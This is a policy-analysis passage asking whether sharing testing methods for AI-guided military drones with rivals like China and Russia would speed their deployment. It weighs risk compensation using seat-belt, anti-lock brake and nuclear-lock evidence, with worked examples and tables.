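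This also helps explain why armies at war accept software that others would reject. Suppose jamming leaves piloted drones with a 15% success rate, and an untested self-guided drone succeeds 40% of the time. A peacetime army might send the self-guided drone back to the factory, but an army under attack will use it because it destroys more than twice as many targets. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, made the same point in 2024: "Ukrainians don't specify perfection. They can't afford that."

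Ukraine has mostly automated parts of drone attacks. A programmer in its National Guard called this "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or guiding the drone in its final approach, in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Ukrainian officials said in October 2026 that people still decide when to use lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). An army can accept software that it would not trust to choose targets alone if a person still approves each attack.

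Russia has gone further with the V2U, the drone that can reportedly choose its own targets. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. Russia has kept revising and using the V2U despite civilian casualties, so the risk of hitting civilians evidently has not kept it out of service.

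Russia does much of its drone testing in combat. Civilian engineers and volunteers build new designs in garages, and the state pays for mass production only after a design has worked in battle. Private drone schools let trainees try out new models and pass their complaints to the engineers. This process quickly shows whether a drone can hit targets, but it is much worse at showing whether the drone hits only the intended ones, because nobody at the front has to count mistaken strikes.

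For a state like Russia, methods that only reduce wrongful strikes would probably add few weapons, because fear of such strikes is not what keeps its weapons out of service. Methods that help drones find targets could add many, because Russia orders large numbers of whatever works. Better testing also would not make up for a shortage of parts. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar identified in Russian unmanned systems came from American companies, and sanctions could cut off that supply.

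The same army may also behave differently once a war starts. A cautious PLA might keep unproven drones in storage for years, then release them all in the first week of a war over Taiwan. Accidents would be most likely when they were most dangerous. If another state had shared testing methods with China earlier, it might have prevented some of these accidents, but China might also have had more approved drones ready on the first day.

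### Does testing speed up adoption?

American defence officials and advisers often argue that testing speeds adoption, because commanders and soldiers use what they trust. Sam Bendett of CNA, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, made a similar argument in Breaking Defense about Russia and Ukraine. He thought both were moving slowly to get AI drones right and would produce them in large numbers once they had. Bresnick found that Chinese defence writers also see testing as essential for trust.

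If testing puts American drones into service sooner, it would probably do the same for Chinese drones. An official who defends testing at home on these grounds can't easily claim that teaching China to test would leave its forces unchanged. Stronger evidence that testing speeds deployment therefore also strengthens the case against sharing the methods.

The war in Ukraine only partly supports the claim. If Russia did withdraw the Lancet's software, skipping tests slowed it down. But both armies later adopted AI guidance quickly without long formal trials, because soldiers could see it working. The Pentagon's request to cut funding for its operational test office also fits poorly with the claim, since it suggests leaders in a hurry to field weapons see at least some testing as a delay.

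Testing may well delay first use but speed up wide use. Suppose one army skips a six-month trial and issues 100 drones immediately. The drones attack the wrong vehicles, and commanders refuse to use the next model for two years. Another army completes the trial, fixes the fault and issues 1,000. After a year, the second army has far more drones in use, even though it started six months later.

This would be hard to check by comparing weapons programmes, because a rich programme can afford both more testing and faster production. An army could learn more by giving the test results for one drone model to a random half of its units and recording how often each unit flies that model over the next year.

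Accurate test results will increase use of a system only if commanders underestimate it. Suppose they will field any drone that picks the right vehicle at least 75% of the time. An accurate test would lead them to field a drone that is right 80% of the time if they had assumed 60%, but to withdraw one that is right 60% of the time if they had assumed 90%. Probasco and colleagues warn that China may rely too heavily on AI decision aids, which could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Teaching the PLA to test those aids might make it use them less, which a rival worried about those risks would welcome. But the country sharing the test methods can't choose which systems the PLA then tests.

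### Methods, or somewhere to use them?

Even if distrust is holding the PLA back, the PLA may not be short of testing methods, since many are public. The Chinese writers ask for common standards and ways of running simulations, but also for test sites for unmanned equipment and standard datasets for AI-guided missiles.

Any engineer can calculate that showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 flights without a failure. Flying them is much harder, because the testers need land, target vehicles, jammers and bad weather. If each flight costs $20,000, the trial costs about $6 million, and the average PLA contract in the CSET data would pay for about 13 flights.

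Realistic data are harder still to obtain. Chinese writers complain that the PLA's exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. China studies the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, but it can learn only so much from a war it isn't fighting, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026). By contrast, Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that a company called Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI drones on 500,000 hours of footage from that war. An archive like this would help Chinese testers far more than another handbook would, but Chinese engineers could also use it to train better weapons.

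The PLA also needs testers who don't depend on the supplier. In its September article, CETC warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and listed five abilities to check, including survivability and situational awareness. This is sensible advice, but CETC sells to the PLA, so someone else has to run the trial and have the authority to fail the product. As with safety reviewers, a foreign government can't supply that authority.

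General methods alone are therefore unlikely to bring many Chinese weapons into service, but combat footage or time on a good test range might. That could change as the PLA buys more test equipment and gathers more data, because advice on how to use ranges and testers would be much more useful to it once it has them.

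## Would safer systems be used more aggressively?

Commanders decide how often to use a weapon, where, and under how much supervision. If the weapon becomes safer, they may send it on missions they used to consider too dangerous. This would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each act less dangerous. Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, described it as a tendency to "use up" the added safety.

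RAND applies this worry to Chinese AI with a comparison to seatbelts and brakes. It expects that China would be more likely to use AI in strategically important roles if the AI were dependable and controllable. Systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable might then start a crisis that the old ones could not have started, because they would have stayed in storage.

### How much extra use cancels a safety gain

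The basic arithmetic is

expected accidents = number of uses × chance of an accident per use

An army that flies 1,000 drone missions a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on each, would average one accident a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 1 in 4,000 would reduce accidents only if the army flew fewer than 4,000 missions a year. The last column of the table applies if the army is at war and half of its missions destroy a target.

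| Missions a year | Chance of an accident | Accidents a year | Targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (before the safeguard) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.25 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 |

If a safeguard makes each use k times safer and use grows g-fold, the army uses up this share of the safety gain:

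(g − 1) / (k − 1)

If each mission becomes four times safer, total expected harm falls by three quarters as long as the number of missions stays the same. Doubling the missions would cancel a third of that reduction, and flying six times as many would raise expected harm to one and a half times its original level.

Deliberate harm grows with use even when accidents don't. At 2,000 missions the army has half as many accidents as before but destroys twice as many targets. In a war against the sender, those targets are the sender's tanks and crews. Deliberate harm has no real equivalent in road safety, because hardly any drivers try to hit people. On peacetime patrols the last column would be zero, and the sender would care mainly about the accidents.

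### What drivers did with safer cars

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from roads. American rules of 1966 required new cars to have seat belts and other safety devices, and engineers' studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without the rules, and in 1975 he reported no benefit. Peltzman and Strong write in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016) that the rules appeared to cause more accidents but less harmful ones, leaving the number of drivers killed unchanged.

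Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work", though he still thinks that people respond to safety rules by taking some extra risk. The dispute is over how much extra risk they take. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also looked at changes over time and found some extra risk-taking, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it.

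Pedestrian deaths are a cleaner test because seat belts can't protect pedestrians. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), tested this with figures from every American state for 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look like a cause of deaths, so they used the dates of the states' seat belt laws to isolate changes in belt use caused by the laws.

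Seat belts clearly saved people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. That is well below the government's figure of 5,536, but careless driving doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. The main estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. A few alternative calculations did, mostly those that gave populous states more weight, so it remains possible that some drivers compensated for the belts by driving less carefully.

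Anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, are a harder case. They work very well on test tracks. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without them. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), reports that the two groups crashed about equally often, though in different ways. Many people treat this result as the classic proof of risk compensation. Evans, who worked for General Motors, thinks the brakes probably still reduced the total harm, because the crashes they seem to have caused were less severe than those they prevented.

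Other results for these brakes are mixed. In Canadian insurance data that Evans cites, cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more severe. These two changes almost cancel out (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lent drivers cars that recorded their driving, for one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without. The type of brake made no significant difference to their speed, distance from the car ahead or how often they overtook.

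People may also fail to benefit from a safety device because they can't use it properly. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found that women and older men had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes, even if they knew how the system worked. One suggested explanation was that younger men were physically better able to use the brakes. A disappointing accident record is therefore weak evidence of recklessness unless researchers also measure how people behave.

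Racing drivers come closest to cancelling out a safety gain by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studies Formula One and estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. From 1963 to 1973, changes in safety left the number of driver casualties about the same. Drivers reacted more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them.

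### Are commanders more like commuters or racing drivers?

People can respond to a safety improvement only if they notice it, and they have little reason to respond unless they benefit from taking more risk. A commuter who wears a seat belt gains a few minutes by speeding, while a racing driver can win a race by taking more risk. Taxi drivers probably fall somewhere in between, since a faster trip leaves time for another fare.

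Armies resemble racing drivers on both counts. Commanders gain from attacking more targets or patrolling closer to a rival. They are also very likely to notice the improvement, because assurance is meant to give them evidence that they can rely on the weapon. An assurance case showing that the drone's accidents had fallen to a quarter of their previous level would probably change their plans, while a hidden improvement to its software might not.

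How an army responds to a safer system also depends on how much the fear of accidents was holding it back. Imagine an army with 1,000 possible missions, whose value to its commanders runs evenly from 100 points down to 0. The commanders fly a mission only if its value exceeds the expected harm from an accident, which is the chance of an accident times how bad they think one would be. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 per mission. A cautious army that rates an accident at 90,000 points expects 90 points of harm per mission, so it flies only the 100 most valuable missions. A careless army that rates the same accident at 20,000 points expects 20 points of harm per mission, so it flies 800.

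| Army | Missions, before and after a fourfold safety gain | Accidents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 → 775 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| Careless | 800 → 950 | 0.80 → 0.24 |

The safeguard nearly doubles the cautious army's accidents, although they remain rare, but it cuts the careless army's accidents by 70% because that army was already flying most of its missions. A careless rival is therefore again the better candidate for help, though it may be the one the sender trusts least.

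### Locks, missile alerts and unassembled bombs

In the 1960s, some American officials feared that locks on Soviet nuclear missiles would make the Soviet Union more likely to put all its missiles on alert in a crisis. Without locks, a leader has to worry that an alert gives officers the means to launch without permission. If the officers need a code from the leader, the leader can order the alert with less fear of losing control. Each missile is then less likely to be launched by mistake, but the other side sees a whole force preparing to launch and may prepare its own.

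The political scientist Peter Feaver and others later raised a similar objection to giving Pakistan locks. Outside experts believed that Pakistan stored its weapons unassembled, a crude but effective protection because a thief would have to collect the parts and put them together. With locks, Pakistan might feel safe enough to keep its weapons assembled and ready, and the locks would then replace the older safeguard instead of adding to it.

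The reply was that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway, and that without locks they would be least protected at the most dangerous time. Either argument can be right, depending on how long the weapons would be assembled. In an invented example, the chance of an accidental or unauthorised explosion is 1 in a million per year while the weapons are unassembled, 100 in a million while they are assembled without locks, and 10 in a million while assembled with locks.

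| Arrangement | Chance of an explosion per year |
|---|---|
| No locks, assembled for 10 days of crisis | 3.7 in a million |
| Locks, assembled for the same 10 days | 1.2 in a million |
| Locks, assembled all year | 10 in a million |

With these figures, locks reduce the risk if Pakistan then keeps its weapons assembled for fewer than about 110 days a year. If, without locks, crises would have led it to keep them assembled for more than about 33 days a year, locks reduce the risk even if it responds by keeping them assembled all year. American officials could not know the real figures, and nobody can compare the same arsenal with and without locks.

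The reply also covers only accidents and unauthorised use. Weapons that are always assembled leave less time for diplomacy before a deliberate attack. India might see the higher readiness as preparation for war, whatever Pakistan's reason for it.

### How an army could use up the safety of its AI

The operator's attention is the older safeguard in armed AI, much as keeping bombs unassembled is in Pakistan. Suppose 1 in 100 attack requests from a drone's network is a mistake, and an operator who supervises only that drone catches 90% of the mistakes. Then 1 request in 1,000 leads to a wrongful attack. Engineers improve the network until 1 request in 400 is a mistake. Because the network is more reliable, the army gives each operator eight drones, and the hurried operators catch only 20% of the mistakes. Now 1 request in 500 leads to a wrongful attack, twice the old rate, even though the network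 makes mistakes a quarter as often.

An army that trusts its AI might also let it act faster, and Evans's data on anti-lock brakes suggest that this could endanger others. On wet roads, cars with these brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped sooner than the driver behind could. An air-defence battery that fires after two seconds instead of twenty may likewise protect its own side better but leave the crew of a stray patrol plane no time to identify themselves. A rival may then shorten its own delays to keep up.

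Where the army uses the weapon can matter more to the sender than how often. Suppose an army flies 1,000 drone missions a year, 100 of them near the sender's ships, and each mission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. If that chance falls to 1 in 4,000 and the army then flies 2,000 missions a year, half of them near the ships, its expected accidents fall from 1 to 0.5 a year in total but rise from 0.1 to 0.25 near the ships. Accidents could also rise over towns, where the army previously considered the drones too unreliable to use.

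The war in Ukraine shows another way that systems can come to be used more widely. Bondar found that autonomous navigation let Ukraine destroy each target with far fewer drones. An army with more targets than drones will send the spare drones after other targets, so it makes about as many flights but does several times as much damage to the enemy. This increases deliberate harm as risk compensation does, but the mechanism is different because fear of accidents plays no part.

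Russia has not let civilian casualties limit its use of drones, so safer drones probably wouldn't make it much more aggressive. An army that has held its drones back, as parts of the Chinese armed forces may have, could increase its use much more if they became safer.

A wargame could test whether officers use safer systems more aggressively. Researchers would give all the officers the same drones and crisis, but tell a random half that the chance of an accident per mission is 1 in 1,000 and the other half that it is 1 in 4,000. They would count how many missions each group ordered, how close the drones came to the other side, and how many drones each operator had to supervise. If the second group ordered more than four times as many missions, it would expect more accidents than the first, despite the lower risk per mission. However, players face no real consequences for a simulated accident,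 so they may be bolder than they would be in command of a real force.

### Restraints that prevent compensation

Some safeguards, such as a network that makes fewer mistakes or an abort function that works more often, leave commanders free to use a weapon more aggressively. Others restrict the aggressive use that would offset the gain in safety.

| How the army might use up a safety gain | A restraint that would prevent it |
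|---|---|
| Giving each operator more drones | The control station accepts only a set number of drones per operator |
| Approving attacks faster | The operator can't approve until the picture has been on screen for a set time |
| Flying closer to a rival's forces | The drone can't enter a wide zone around the border |
| Flying more missions | The two states agree on a limit for patrols |

Even these restraints can lead to some risk-taking. A commander who trusts a geographic limit may order patrols right up to the line, where a small navigation error puts the drone over the border. A wider zone leaves more room for such errors. A minimum viewing time is harder to exploit, because it slows every approval and gives the commander no reason to order more approvals.

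The recipient could loosen most of these restraints at any time, as with other software limits. If both sides agreed to the same limits and could check on each other, each would have a reason to keep them.

A rule's effect also depends on how it is enforced. Cohen and Einav found that seat belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points when police could stop a driver for that offence alone, but by only about 11 points when they needed another reason to stop the car. An army that limits how many drones an operator may supervise, but checks only after an accident, has the weaker kind of enforcement.

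RAND notes that cooperation on some nontechnical topics, which could include how an army organises safety work, could have the same seatbelts-and-brakes effect. A good review process gives commanders confidence, so a rival that learns of one might fly more missions. The country sharing the process would at least have revealed less about its own technology.
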